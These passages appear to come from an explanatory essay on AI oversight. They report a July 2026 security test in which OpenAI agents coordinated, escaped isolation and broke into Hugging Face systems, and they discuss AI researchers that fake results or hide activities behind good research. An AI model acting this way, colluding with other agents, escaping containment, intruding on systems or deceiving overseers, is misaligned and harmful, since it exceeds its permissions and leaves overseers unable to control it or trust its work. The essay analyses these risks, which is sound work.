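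Oversight of AI agents can already fail. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another, got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is strong evidence that current agents sometimes act well outside their instructions and that current safeguards don't always contain them. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the agents were not superhuman in general, and people discovered and investigated what had happened. More capable agents might be better at avoiding discovery, but developers can build better safeguards now that they know what to look for.

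Poor control may also slow the process. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems in automated research. If its AI researchers ignored instructions or faked results, the company would get less useful work from them and would have a commercial reason to solve the problem before going further. That reason disappears if a system does excellent research while hiding its other activities, because the company would see only the research.
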